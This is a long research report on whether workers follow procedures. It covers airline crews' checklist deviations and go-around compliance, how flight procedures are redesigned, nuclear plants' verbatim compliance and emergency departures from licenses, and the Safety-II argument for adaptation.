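Crews caught and corrected 18 percent of the deviations. They caught about half of the wrongly set systems, which are easier to notice, but only one of the 113 cases in which a pilot omitted a required verification. Monitoring captains corrected 28 percent of the first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers corrected 12 percent of the captain's. First officers may have noticed less, or they may have been reluctant to correct a superior.

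Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations from procedure on 31 of the flights. They found that 89 percent had no visible effect, about 9 percent put the aircraft in an undesired state, and 2 percent led to further errors.

Their explanations, which they call somewhat speculative, mostly concern attention and habit. A pilot who has run a checklist thousands of times can recite it without effort, and reading each item aloud feels slow. Someone who expects a switch to be in the right position may look at it without noticing that it is in the wrong one. Interruptions make people forget what they were about to do. Careless verification rarely has consequences, so pilots get no signal that their habits are getting worse.

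Dismukes and Berman also blame airlines that demand strict compliance while pressing pilots to save time and fuel. Pilots may then conclude that the airline is not serious about its procedures. In their study, crews on late flights did not deviate significantly more often than other crews, but only 15 flights were late, so this is weak evidence about the effect of time pressure.

### Do violations lead to other errors?

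In Klinect's data, flights with more violations also had more unintentional errors. Flights with no violations averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, those with one violation averaged 3.9, and those with two or more averaged 7.5. Overall, crews that broke procedures on purpose were two to three times as likely to make other errors or mishandle threats.

Violations surely cause some errors. A pilot who skips a checklist, for example, may miss a switch that it would have reminded him to check. But Klinect also said that only about 20 percent of the violations led to another error or an undesired aircraft state. If each of those produced one further error, a single violation would add an average of about 0.2 errors to a flight. Flights with one violation had 1.8 more errors than flights with none. Unless observers missed most of the links between violations and errors, something else must explain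 most of the difference.

Klinect's figures are evidence against harder flights causing both more violations and more errors, because all the groups met about the same number of threats, though some threats may have been worse than others. Flight length is not an obvious explanation either, since Dismukes and Berman found no correlation between it and the number of deviations.

Some crews may be less careful than others. Dismukes and Berman found that crews who deviated more before takeoff also tended to deviate more during the rest of the flight. The correlation was 0.54, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This leaves most of the variation unexplained, and part of the correlation may come from the observer. Berman recorded more checklist deviations in the aircraft he knew best, which would raise his counts both before and after takeoff.

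Skill may matter as well. *The NOTECHS+*, a paper on assessing pilots' teamwork and judgment, summarizes a study by Thomas of 323 flights at a Southeast Asian airline. Crews that were better at making decisions and keeping track of their situation also managed threats better. However, a single trait probably does not account for both violations and errors. Earlier research cited in *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* links violations more closely to attitudes, and errors more closely to mental abilities such as processing information.

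A crew can also look careless because its members have just met. On the eight flights where the pilots were flying together for the first time, Berman counted an average of 22.4 deviations per flight, compared with 14.2 on the other flights. With so few flights, the difference could be due to chance, but the larger group of crews on their first day together also deviated more.

The way observers record intent may exaggerate the link too. Klinect acknowledged that observers cannot know what pilots intend. If a crew misses the same callout four or five times during one phase of a flight, observers record the missed calls together as one intentional violation. A forgetful crew could therefore be classed as intentional violators, and forgetful crews presumably make more errors of other kinds. Dismukes and Berman did not try to separate deliberate from accidental deviations, because in most cases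 they could not confidently tell which was which.

The best test would be to watch the same pilots on many flights and see whether they make more errors on the days when they skip part of a procedure. Dismukes and Berman had hoped to observe a number of crews twice, but scheduling problems meant they could do this with only two. The LOSA Collaborative's much larger collection of observations is also hard to use for this test, because its observers do not record who was flying, an anonymity that encourages pilots to behave normally.

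So far, there is better evidence that crews who violate procedures are likely to make other errors than that the violations cause those errors. An airline could therefore treat violations as a warning sign, but it could not assume that making a careless crew read its checklists aloud would reduce the crew's errors to the level of a careful crew.

### Could the crews have followed the rules?

Most of the common violations involved rules that pilots could have followed. They could have read the checklist, which was in the cockpit, and waited until they were off the runway to start their taxi duties. Abandoning a landing takes extra fuel and time, but crews train for it. Berman saw nine crews reach the final checkpoint of an unstable approach, where they were supposed to abandon the landing, and eight of them landed anyway.

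The altitude callout is a less clear case. Berman estimated that crews missed it about a third of the time. The pilot has only a few seconds to make it, and if air traffic control calls during those seconds, Dismukes and Berman think the pilot is right to deal with the radio first. The rule is workable on most flights but not on a few, and a count of missed callouts does not show which were missed because the rule was unworkable.

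Rules can also conflict. One LOSA observer watched a Boeing 777 crew after air traffic control had told them to keep to 160 knots on approach. The captain told the first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet, and they set a speed of 126 knots. The first officer offered to set 160, but the captain refused. The captain may have been unable to meet both demands, but he could have told the controller so and did not.

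The percentages of flights with a violation also make rule-breaking look more common than it is, because crews have many opportunities to break a rule on every flight. One of the airlines in Dismukes and Berman's study had ten checklists with 197 items between them. If a crew had 200 opportunities to break a rule and an independent 1 in 300 chance of doing so each time, it would break at least one rule on 49 percent of its flights. Dismukes and Berman estimated that the rate of deviations in their study was probably well under 1 percent of opportunities.

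It is more informative to see whether the deviations cluster around certain crews or certain rules. Crews made at most two checklist deviations on 31 of Berman's flights, and between three and 13 on the other 29. The crews with few deviations followed procedures that others did not, which suggests that the procedures were usually workable, at least where the crews had the same ones. If nearly every crew skips the same step, there is more reason to suspect that the step is unworkable.

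Berman found one such case, a descent checklist that pilots were supposed to use as a second check but that most used as their only check. Dismukes and Berman concluded that the procedure might not work well in practice, though nothing they describe made it impossible to follow. Crews may simply have found the first check redundant. Someone would still have to determine whether they were right, because the first check included an instrument scan that the checklist left out.

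## Do crews comply more when checklists and flight rules are redesigned?

Airlines can rewrite procedures when crews skip steps, and NASA has published research on how to do this since 1990. One US airline recorded about 80 percent fewer procedural errors after thoroughly redesigning its procedures. Few other before-and-after measurements seem to exist, and none of them resolves how to handle the rule crews ignore most, which requires them to abandon an unstable approach.

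### The NASA checklist studies

In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-82 crashed moments after takeoff from Detroit, killing 156 people. The pilots had not extended the flaps, which increase a wing's lift at low speed, or run the taxi checklist, which would have reminded them to do so. After this accident and one involving an Air New Orleans Jetstream, US accident investigators asked the FAA to have researchers find out whether some ways of presenting a checklist worked better than others. NASA began its studies as a result, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2023).

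Degani and Wiener (1990) examined the design and use of checklists in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*. Their *Cockpit Checklists* (1993) describes a field study in which they watched 42 crews on 72 flights and interviewed pilots. Some pilots read out several items at once or failed to check each other's settings. Others saw a switch in the wrong position but believed it was set correctly. Crews also left checklists unfinished, often after an interruption.

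Designers disagreed about how long a checklist should be. The nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation (1991) described an engineering view, that a list meant to confirm the aircraft's configuration should include every item, and a psychological view, that it should suit the people who read it. Dismukes and Berman later found that crews made more checklist deviations in the phases of flight with more checklist items, roughly in proportion. Halving a checklist might therefore halve the deviations, but only because crews would have half as many items to get wrong. Crews would not necessarily take more care over the remaining items, and nobody would double-check the removed ones.

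### A checklist run while taxiing

Many crews have prepared for takeoff while taxiing. The captain steers, and the first officer sets the flaps, reads the checklist, answers the radio and is also supposed to look out for other aircraft. *Designing Flightdeck Procedures* (Barshi, Mauro and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the risk with two incidents. In one, something interrupted the crew just when they usually set the flaps, and they later had to reject the takeoff. In the other, the crew missed a turn while busy with the same preparations, followed the wrong taxiway and ended up on a runway.

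Barshi and colleagues trace both incidents to the same conflict between the procedure and taxiing, and would resolve it by moving the procedure to another time. An airline could, for example, have crews set the flaps and run the checklist before the aircraft starts to taxi. The more obvious remedies, adding a flap check just before the runway and making the first officer call out the name of every taxiway, would both give the first officer more to do at a busy time.

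Interruptions are dangerous because experienced pilots work largely by habit, with each step prompting the next. In their book *The Multitasking Myth* (2009), Loukia Loukopoulos, Key Dismukes and Immanuel Barshi compared airline manuals with what happens in the cockpit. The manuals described a predictable sequence of tasks under the crew's control, but on real flights, radio calls and other people's requests kept interrupting it. Crews had to do several tasks at once or put one off. A pilot who delays setting the flaps because of slush on the taxiway has to remember to set them later, without the step that normally prompts it.

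Moving a checklist would not prevent every omission. In 42 cases, Dismukes and Berman saw a pilot leave out a checklist item, give the wrong response or do only part of what was required, and many of the omissions happened without any visible interruption. Another 31 cases involved poor timing. One captain called for the taxi checklist as the aircraft neared a runway intersection, so the first officer looked down when both pilots should have been looking outside.

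Adding checks may not help either. In 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with the cabin pressurization set to manual instead of automatic. They had missed the setting during their preflight preparations and again on two checklists. Both pilots apparently passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people aboard died when the plane ran out of fuel and crashed.

### From philosophy to practices

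Degani and Wiener (1994), in *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, argued that an airline should base its policies on an operating philosophy and its procedures on those policies. The procedures would then guide practices, meaning what crews do on the flight. For example, an airline's philosophy might be that both pilots should watch where the aircraft is going whenever it moves on the ground. Its policy could then be that crews do not run checklists while taxiing, and its procedure would put the takeoff checklist earlier. If crews who were late still ran the checklist while taxiing, the airline would know which principle they were giving up.

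Degani and Wiener believed that pilots would conform more closely to procedures designed this way. Barshi and colleagues warn that pilots may choose not to comply if the procedures for one operation are strict while those for a similar operation leave a lot to the captain's judgment.

Their guidance has seven steps, from deciding whether a procedure needs changing to monitoring how crews use the new one. Designers should first ask whether the airline needs a procedure at all, because unnecessary ones encourage noncompliance. Each procedure should state its purpose, when to use it, who does each step, how to do it and how to confirm that it worked. If a draft conflicts with the rest of the crew's work, the designers can move a step to another time, give it to the other pilot or change the step itself. Pilots who did not help design the procedure should then try it in a simulator and on real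 flights, so that it has "a chance to fail" before the airline depends on it.

### What happened after redesigns

Dismukes and Berman say that many airlines changed their checklists to follow Degani and Wiener's advice, but no published study seems to have measured whether their crews then complied more. Berman later saw several of the habits that Degani and Wiener had described. The new designs evidently did not eliminate those habits but may have made them less common.

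The best before-and-after evidence comes from a project at a major US airline, reported in *Human Oriented Procedure Design*, an undated summary from Decision Research, an Oregon research institute. A team of pilots first described the airline's normal operations and listed the points where problems occurred, and cognitive scientists helped them work out why. The team then dropped many approach and landing tasks or moved them to the cruise, when pilots have less to do.

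Trained observers rode in the jump seat while pilots flew with the old procedures, and again after some of the same pilots had learned the new ones. Errors fell immediately. The airline adopted the new procedures, and when the researchers checked again four and eight months later, procedural errors were down by about 80 percent. Results were similar for routine and safety-critical items. Barshi and colleagues report an 84 percent drop in "one carefully evaluated case". This is probably the same project, since Mauro works at Decision Research.

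This is encouraging, but the summary mentions no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from recent training or from pilots knowing the airline was testing the procedures. The observers presumably knew which procedures each crew was using. Removing steps also left fewer opportunities for error. These explanations seem too weak to explain an 80 percent drop, especially one that lasted for months. However, the researchers counted procedural errors in general, so the result does not show whether pilots became more willing to follow the rules or just found them easier to remember. The summary also gives no figures for accidents or incidents.

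### The go-around rule

An approach is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast, off the correct path, descending too quickly or not yet set up for landing. The aircraft may then land hard or touch down too far along the runway to stop before the end. Airlines require crews on an unstable approach to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. This rule is aviation's closest equivalent to an AI developer's pause commitment, because it specifies in advance when people must stop.

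About 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and crews abandon only about 3 percent of those, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). At those rates, crews would land from about 388 of the 400 unstable approaches in every 10,000. In the full report, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) add that the rate had been similar for years. But a couple of airlines told them privately that their crews complied close to 100 percent of the time. If that is true, crews can follow the rule to go around, and it is burdensome rather than unworkable.

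Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54 percent of all airline accidents. They appear to multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65 percent) by the share of runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the runway, that a go-around could have avoided (83 percent). But excursions make up only 33 percent of accidents, so the 83 percent figure supports an estimate closer to 27 percent. Elsewhere their report applies a similar percentage to all approach and landing accidents, which would justify the higher estimate, so it is unclear which estimate is right.

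Going around can also be dangerous. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit. If every crew in the example complied, there would be 400 go-arounds instead of 12, and about 40 of them might be hazardous. The actual number would probably be lower, because crews who knew they would have to go around from an unstable approach would presumably try harder to stabilize in time.

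### Why crews land anyway

The Foundation commissioned an anonymous online survey, which 2,340 pilots completed. Each described a recent unstable approach that had ended in either a landing or a go-around. Pilots who had experienced both described one chosen at random.

Most pilots who landed had not thought the situation dangerous. On a six-point scale, the randomly assigned pilots rated the risk at 2.4 on average when describing a landing and 4.2 when describing a go-around. The go-arounds also more often involved wind shear, poor visibility or a slippery runway, which suggests that pilots were judging the risk themselves instead of applying the rule. They may also have remembered a landing as less risky because it ended well.

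The pilots who landed also rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how much various factors had influenced them. Their own experience averaged 2.7, pressure from colleagues or the profession 1.8, commercial pressure such as schedules and passenger connections 1.6, and pressure from the company less than 1.3. Pilots may not notice every pressure on them, but these ratings do not suggest that airlines were ordering crews to land. In hindsight, the pilots tended to agree that they should not have continued.

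Other crew members influenced the decision. Pilots who went around recalled someone prompting the crew to do so in 56 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for those who landed. Fewer than half of the pilots who landed said their company reprimanded crews for flying unstable approaches.

Blajev and Curtis conclude that these pilots found their companies' criteria unrealistic, but concede that the pilots may partly be rationalizing. The survey gives some reason to suspect this, because even pilots who had only landed from unstable approaches in the past five years leaned toward agreeing with the company policy they had not followed. They rated their agreement at 4.4 out of 6, compared with 4.8 for pilots who had only gone around.

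Managers had a poor idea of how often crews complied. Of 128 who answered a separate survey, 34 estimated the compliance rate for the whole industry, and their estimates averaged 20 percent. Many airlines' flight-data systems reported an approach only if it broke more than one of the criteria, although the rule usually required a go-around if it broke any of them. Crews could reasonably infer that their managers did not take the smaller deviations seriously.

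### The proposal to change the criteria

Under the Foundation's existing guidelines, crews were supposed to go around if they were not stable by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather. Blajev and Curtis proposed replacing these limits with three "gates" for all weather.

| Height | Existing guidelines | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Go around if unstable in cloud | Have the flaps and landing gear set, or continue if the aircraft can be stable by 500 feet |
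| 500 feet | Go around if unstable in any weather | Be fully stable, or continue if the aircraft can be stable by 300 feet |
| 300 feet and below | Go around if unstable | Go around if unstable |

Under the proposal, one pilot would also announce at 1,000 feet whether the flaps and landing gear were set, and at 500 and 300 feet whether the aircraft was stable, so that a crew could not pass a gate without a callout.

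Blajev and Curtis argued that crews would take the rule more seriously if it stopped requiring go-arounds from approaches that posed little danger, and that fewer go-arounds would also reduce crews' exposure to the risks of going around. The old guidelines were also not entirely consistent, since they let crews on some visual approaches keep turning toward the runway until they had descended to 300 feet.

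To check that 300 feet was high enough, they considered an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute, about twice the normal rate, with its engines idling. The engines might need eight seconds to produce enough power to climb. At 25 feet per second, the aircraft would lose 200 feet in that time and still be 100 feet above the ground. The calculation overstates the loss, because the descent would slow as power increased. But it also assumes the crew acts at once, and four seconds of hesitation would use up the remaining 100 feet. In Premium on Safety (2020), the Foundation's Greg Marshall defended the 300-foot gate on similar grounds, though the article cautioned that things happen quickly at that height.

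One objection is that the proposal lowers the standard to match what crews already do. The pilots in the survey generally thought that an aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet and that they could correct its speed and descent rate until about 500. The new mandatory limit of 300 feet is lower than both. If Rasmussen was right that pressure tends to use up extra margin, crews might come to treat 300 feet as the normal height for becoming stable. A crew that ignores the limit at 500 feet might also ignore it at 300, about 17 seconds later in a normal descent.

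The existing rule apparently stops few crews from landing, since 97 percent of unstable approaches continue to a landing, and this weakens the objection. The rule may still encourage other crews to stabilize early. Much depends on whether crews would obey the lower limit, which a survey cannot establish.

Airlines could also try to improve compliance without lowering the limit. Blajev and Curtis recommended setting compliance targets, discussing every unstable landing with the crew without punishing them, and installing automatic warnings, which they thought might be the most effective measure. They also suggested letting crews adjust some limits before the descent begins. For instance, if a rule requires a go-around when the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, the crew could agree in advance to allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway.

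The project's review committee wanted an operational trial before the Foundation adopted the new gates, and the Foundation asked airlines for comments. No airline appears to have published before-and-after results. Pilots were still debating how to improve go-around decisions in 2021. Albright's *Go-Around Decision-Making* reported that year on a safety briefing at a business-aviation convention and cited the same 3 percent figure.

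A trial would have to measure more than compliance. Suppose 100 aircraft are unstable at 500 feet, 60 of them become stable by 300 feet, and three of the other 40 go around. Compliance is 3 percent under the old 500-foot rule and 7.5 percent under the new 300-foot rule, even though the crews flew the same way. To learn whether the new rule made flying safer, an airline would have to compare how often its aircraft landed hard, touched down too far along the runway or got into trouble during a go-around under each rule.

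## When should nuclear operators follow a procedure word for word?

American nuclear plants generally expect workers to follow procedures exactly as written, a policy called verbatim compliance. No procedure covers every situation, so plants also need ways to correct faulty procedures quickly and to act when there is no time to correct them. Research on maintenance crews suggests that quick corrections may help keep workers following procedures. But in simulated emergencies, following every step would sometimes have made things worse.

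### Verbatim compliance

Under verbatim compliance, a worker who reaches a step that is wrong or impossible must stop, leave the equipment in a safe condition and get the procedure changed before going on. This duty is partly legal. Part 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), which governs most US reactors, requires plants to have written instructions for work that affects the quality of safety equipment, and to follow them.

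Workers do not have to consult every procedure line by line. Plants commonly assign each procedure one of three levels of use.

| Level | How a worker uses the procedure |
|---|---|
| Continuous use | Keeps it in hand, reads each step before doing it, and marks or signs the step afterwards |
| Reference use | Keeps it at the job and checks it as often as necessary |
| Information use | May work from memory and look things up when in doubt |

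Plants typically reserve continuous use for complicated or rare jobs in which a mistake could do immediate harm. The level of use determines only how closely a worker has to consult the text, so someone who does a simple job from memory still has to do what the procedure requires. By these standards, the airline pilots who ran checklists from memory were treating a continuous-use procedure as an information-use one.

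The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating plant, and they attribute some of the problems they find to staff not following procedures properly. These findings can't be used to calculate a rate of violations, because they include only what an inspector happened to notice. The nuclear industry does not seem to publish anything comparable to the airlines' cockpit audits.

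### How Three Mile Island changed emergency procedures

In an emergency, operators once had to work out what had gone wrong and then pick the procedure for that event. This approach failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve opened on the pressurizer, the tank that controls pressure in the reactor's cooling system, and then stuck open. The indicator light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed.

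Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators had learned that a leak would lower both the pressure and the water level in the pressurizer. This time the pressure fell but the level rose, so they concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

After the accident, the NRC required better emergency procedures, and the industry rewrote them around symptoms. Operators now check whether the plant is still performing a few essential functions, such as cooling the core and keeping the sealed containment building around the reactor intact. If one is failing, they follow the procedure for restoring it, even if they do not know the cause. Many of the new procedures still involve some diagnosis, with operators checking a series of instrument readings to find the instructions for a particular event.

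### Emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) examined whether operators could handle a difficult emergency just by following the procedure. Twenty-two crews of four or five people took part at two plants during their regular simulator training. Half were regular shift crews, and half were made up of staff who kept up their operating licenses. The researchers analyzed videotapes of 38 runs.

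In the first emergency, water leaked from the high-pressure system around the reactor into a low-pressure cooling system. A relief valve sent some of the water to a tank inside the containment, the tank burst, and the alarms looked like those of an ordinary leak inside the containment. The procedures therefore led the crews to instructions for the wrong kind of leak. At one plant, the crews eventually reached a step that read "try and identify and isolate the leakage", but it gave no details of how. The other plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but the steps did not always lead to it. Most crews searched for the leak on their own, using diagrams and alarm printouts, while continuing through the official steps.

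The second emergency began when the reactor lost the water supply that carries away its heat. While trying to restore the supply, the crews had to open and then close a relief valve on the pressurizer. The valve kept leaking although the control room showed it as closed, much as happened at Three Mile Island. The procedures gave no guidance about this leak, but most crews found it.

Crews at one plant had blocked the automatic start of safety injection, which pumps emergency water into the cooling system, as the procedure required. A caution said that they might have to start it by hand "if conditions degrade". Most crews did not realize that the decision was up to them, and most let conditions get worse until explicit instructions applied.

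At the other plant, once the crews had restored the water supply, the procedures required them to return to the steps they had been on before they lost it. Some of those steps would have cut off the water again if followed verbatim. Most crews noticed this and skipped them. The industry guidelines behind the procedures had already addressed this problem by leaving it to the operators' judgment, so the crews who skipped the steps were acting as the procedure writers intended, even though they departed from the text.

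Two crews at the second plant decided against safety injection because they thought their own cooling of the plant explained the falling readings, when the valve was actually leaking. In each version of the emergencies, about 10 percent of crews had trouble identifying the problem's source and responding to it. Only about ten crews faced each version, so 10 percent represents a single crew, and the true share could be much higher or lower.

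Roth and colleagues designed these emergencies to be hard, so their study cannot show how often real emergencies go beyond what the procedures cover. But a crew that could only read and carry out the steps would have had trouble in every version.

### The rule for departing from a license

Sometimes the safest action would violate the plant's license. The license includes technical specifications, which cover things like pressure limits and the safety equipment that has to be working. A US regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant depart from them in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no action allowed by the license that would give adequate or equivalent protection can be immediately apparent.

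A companion rule, 50.54(y), requires approval before anyone acts. The lowest rank that may give it is a licensed senior operator, according to the NRC's notice to plant owners, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. A senior operator is always on shift when the reactor is running, so the crew need not wait for permission from headquarters or the NRC. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the plant must notify the NRC of a departure from its technical specifications within an hour and send a written report within 60 days.

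Some new reactors come under a separate set of regulations, Part 53, which contains nearly the same rule. At these plants, however, a "generally licensed reactor operator" may also approve a departure, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The NRC does not license these operators individually.

The emergency rule does not cover departures that would just save money or time. If obeying the license would only cause a needless shutdown, the plant has to ask the NRC not to enforce it. *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes the agency's process for this.

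In March 2011, the director of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant secretly disobeyed his superiors' order to stop pumping seawater into an overheating reactor. He had no guarantee that the pumping could start again, so he announced that it would stop, quietly told the man in charge to continue, and reported to headquarters that it had stopped. He may well have been right about the danger, but if he had been wrong, headquarters would not have known to correct him. The American rule covers license conditions, not orders from headquarters, but it addresses a similar problem by letting operators act at once and requiring them to report it soon afterwards.

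### Do workers comply more when they can get a procedure changed quickly?

Most problems with procedures come up in ordinary work. In *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, Bourrier (1996) studied outages in 1992 and 1993. Outages are scheduled shutdowns for refueling and hundreds of repairs and tests. A plant loses revenue during an outage, so everyone is under pressure to finish on time. The theory Bourrier used predicts that workers constantly bend formal rules, but she found that workers at both plants complied with them.

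Their procedures were far from perfect. One mechanic told her, "It's easy to come to a point where it doesn't work." The mechanic explained that workers got into serious trouble if they didn't follow a procedure, so most of the time they had to get it changed.

At the plant that Bourrier calls A1, only certain engineers could change a maintenance procedure. The plant had as many of these engineers as foremen, and during outages they worked in the foremen's offices. A worker who was stuck told the foreman, who asked an engineer for a change, and both signed it. This usually took very little time.

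At A2, the foreman wrote the change with the crew. If the equipment was important for safety, a committee of senior managers had to approve the change before the crew could use it. The committee met every morning, and at other times if necessary. Its members cared less about the technical details than about how the foreman and crew had determined they needed a change.

A2 wanted fast approvals partly so that workers would not look for ways around a procedure when a delay threatened their schedule. According to Bourrier, workers at a French plant she had studied earlier did find ways around procedures. Managers there also left gaps in the procedures and relied on workers to fill them, which workers did partly to show their competence and keep some independence.

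These observations are only weak evidence that workers follow procedures more closely when they can get them changed quickly. Both American plants changed procedures quickly, but they also had strict discipline and quality inspections, either of which could explain the compliance. The French plant differed from them in many other ways, including its labor relations. Bourrier gives no count of skipped steps, and workers who feared punishment may have hidden some from her. A study that counted departures from procedure at one plant before and after it sped up its approval of procedure changes would be more informative.

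Nor does the comparison show that compliance made the American plants safer, since the French plant had an impressive safety record too.

Changing procedures quickly also takes staff and time. A1 had almost 100 people in its planning center, besides the engineers in the foremen's offices. A2 had only 37 planners, but its senior managers spent part of every morning on procedures. If a plant has nobody available to correct a faulty procedure, that procedure may be unworkable for the workers, even though the plant could pay to fix it.

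A1 was much less willing to change its outage schedule. The plant spent eighteen months preparing for an outage and froze the plan four months before it began. Once work had started, managers discouraged even good ideas for improving the plan. The departments had bargained over the schedule for months, and managers feared that any change would reopen the agreement.

Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, revised its procedures often. A team that included the political scientist Paul Schulman observed the plant for about six months from the fall of 1989. Schulman attributed its reliability largely to continual negotiation among departments, which kept questioning one another's assumptions. The management scholar Kathleen Sutcliffe, quoted in a National Safety Council book review, writes that the plant had 4,303 multistep procedures, each revised up to 27 times. But plants also revise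 procedures when they install new equipment, so these figures don't measure how often workers asked for changes. They also don't measure whether workers followed procedures more closely after the revisions.

### Exact compliance or judgment?

Exact compliance is especially valuable in events that a worker has never experienced. Nobody can learn from practice how to handle an accident that happens once in thousands of years of reactor operation, but engineers can base a procedure on calculations about it. The engineers have not seen the accident either, and they may not have considered the combination of faults that occurs. Even so, Roth and colleagues concluded that emergency procedures had greatly reduced how much operators had to work out for themselves.

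Workers also cannot see everything their actions affect. Some cooling equipment has to stay available during an outage, and a mechanic who opens the wrong valve could disable it. Control room staff have to authorize each job because they know what else is out of service. A foreman at A1 told Bourrier that the technician "may not have the whole picture". This is a good reason to consult someone who does, but it does not justify carrying out a step that everyone involved knows to be wrong.

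Exact compliance also leaves a reliable record. If a crew followed the procedure and signed each step, the next shift knows what state the equipment is in, and engineers investigating a failure know what the crew did. But if workers have to sign for steps they cannot carry out, the record becomes false, and engineers who trust it may be worse off than if they had no record. A plant can keep the record accurate by officially changing the procedure.

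The main argument for letting operators use judgment is that procedures are never complete. Sutcliffe considers blind adherence unwise if it makes people less able to react to surprises. However, judgment is hard to limit to surprises, because a worker in a hurry can find a reason to skip almost any slow step. Operators can also misread a real surprise, as they did at Three Mile Island when they cut back the emergency cooling.

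Workers who use their own judgment while the official rule stays in place also risk being blamed for a failure or an accident. Babeau and Fillol (2008), in *Reading Foucault in Nuclear Plants*, describe this risk at a plant where workers broke rules every day to get the job done. Their superiors could benefit from the shortcuts and still cite the rule if something went wrong.

*The Contribution of Organizational Design to Safety* (Bourrier, 2005) argued that the debate over which departures from procedure to allow had stalled, and that researchers should study how an organization's design produces those departures. At A1 and A2, for example, workers did not have to choose between obeying a faulty procedure and quietly ignoring it.

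Whether workers should follow a procedure word for word depends largely on whether they can safely wait for it to be corrected. A maintenance crew can usually leave the equipment in a safe condition while someone corrects the procedure, so it rarely needs to depart from the text without approval. Operators in an emergency may not have time, because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down and its core can melt within hours without cooling.

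## Should organizations demand compliance or support adaptation?

Some safety researchers argue that organizations put too much effort into making people follow procedures and too little into helping them handle situations the procedures do not fit. Critics reply that workers often cannot see the danger a rule protects them from. Neither side has much experimental evidence. In the best-known trial, an Australian company removed safety rules from 20 of its supermarkets, and the researchers reported a significant fall in injuries only at the ten stores whose leaders also attended workshops.

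### Safety-II and Safety Differently

Hollnagel, who made the distinction between work as imagined and work as done, calls the usual approach to safety "Safety-I". It aims for as few things as possible to go wrong. He thinks managers who take this approach mostly react to accidents and see people as a hazard. His alternative, "Safety-II", aims for as many things as possible to go right. Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) reprints his comparison of the two to criticize it.

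Hollnagel argues that work usually succeeds because people adjust to varying conditions. The same adjustments occasionally lead to an accident. An investigator who studies only the accident may recommend banning the adjustment without knowing how often it had kept the work going. Hollnagel therefore wants investigators to understand how people usually do the job successfully before they explain the accident.

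Sidney Dekker, who founded a safety research group at Griffith University in Australia, calls his version Safety Differently. As *The Woolworths Project* (Oberg, 2017) summarizes it, managers should see workers as the solution rather than the problem, and build up whatever helps work go well instead of just counting injuries. They should also treat safety as an ethical duty to people, not as paperwork. Dekker's examples of what helps include a boss who is willing to hear bad news.

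Supporters of adaptation do not all agree on how much control managers should keep. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues) contrasts centralized control with "guided adaptability", in which managers still do some guiding. Dekker co-wrote that paper, but he has also called for "Safety Anarchists" who "trust people more than process".

### Dekker's double bind

Dekker (2003) argues in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* that a procedure is only one resource among several, because nobody can write down every circumstance in which it applies. Safety therefore depends on people's skill in judging when and how to adapt it. Many organizations instead assume that a procedure is the safest way to do a job and that safety comes from following it.

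Dekker gives the example of airline mechanics, who may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with many faults for its next flight, sometimes without the right tools or parts. Their supervisors take a signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, but to the mechanics it means that they got the job done. He also points to US aircraft carriers, whose crews worked new aircraft into their routines without a manual and had a remarkable safety record.

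Following a rule can even be fatal. A forest fire overtook a crew at Mann Gulch, Montana, in 1949, and according to Dekker, the firefighters who died were those who followed the rule to carry their tools everywhere.

People who meet a surprise can therefore fail by sticking to a procedure that no longer fits, and be blamed for inflexibility, or by adapting it badly, and be blamed for breaking the rules. Dekker calls this a double bind. His main case is the Swissair flight that crashed near Halifax, Canada, in 1998 after smoke appeared in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early so they could land. The captain told him not to descend too fast and insisted on completing the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread, and all 229 people aboard died.

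The case illustrates the dilemma better than it shows the harm of failing to adapt. Canadian investigators later concluded that the fire would have prevented a safe landing even if the crew had headed for Halifax at the first unusual smell.

Dekker expects punishment to worsen the double bind, and a simple calculation helps explain why. Suppose a worker believes the procedure has a probability *p* of being wrong for the situation. Let *F* be the loss from following a wrong procedure and *A* the loss from departing from a right one. Departing has the lower expected loss if *p* × *F* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, that is, if *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *F*).

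If following a wrong procedure is as bad as departing from a right one, the worker should depart once the probability that the procedure is wrong passes 50 percent. If the threat of punishment makes a bad departure three times as bad for the worker, the threshold rises to 75 percent. Workers will then make fewer bad departures, but they will also follow more wrong procedures, and in a fire they may not have time to become that certain. Relaxing discipline has the opposite effect. To reduce both mistakes, workers have to get better at telling when a procedure is wrong.

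Dekker therefore wants organizations to study why people depart from procedures and to train them to do so well. An airline could, for example, teach pilots which tasks to drop first when they are overloaded. He admitted that researchers did not yet know much about how to teach this skill.

His evidence consists of selected cases. He rightly warns against inferring much from the violations that investigators find after an accident, but the same caution applies to accidents in which people followed the rules. We cannot learn from Mann Gulch how often a rule saves people who would rather have ignored it.

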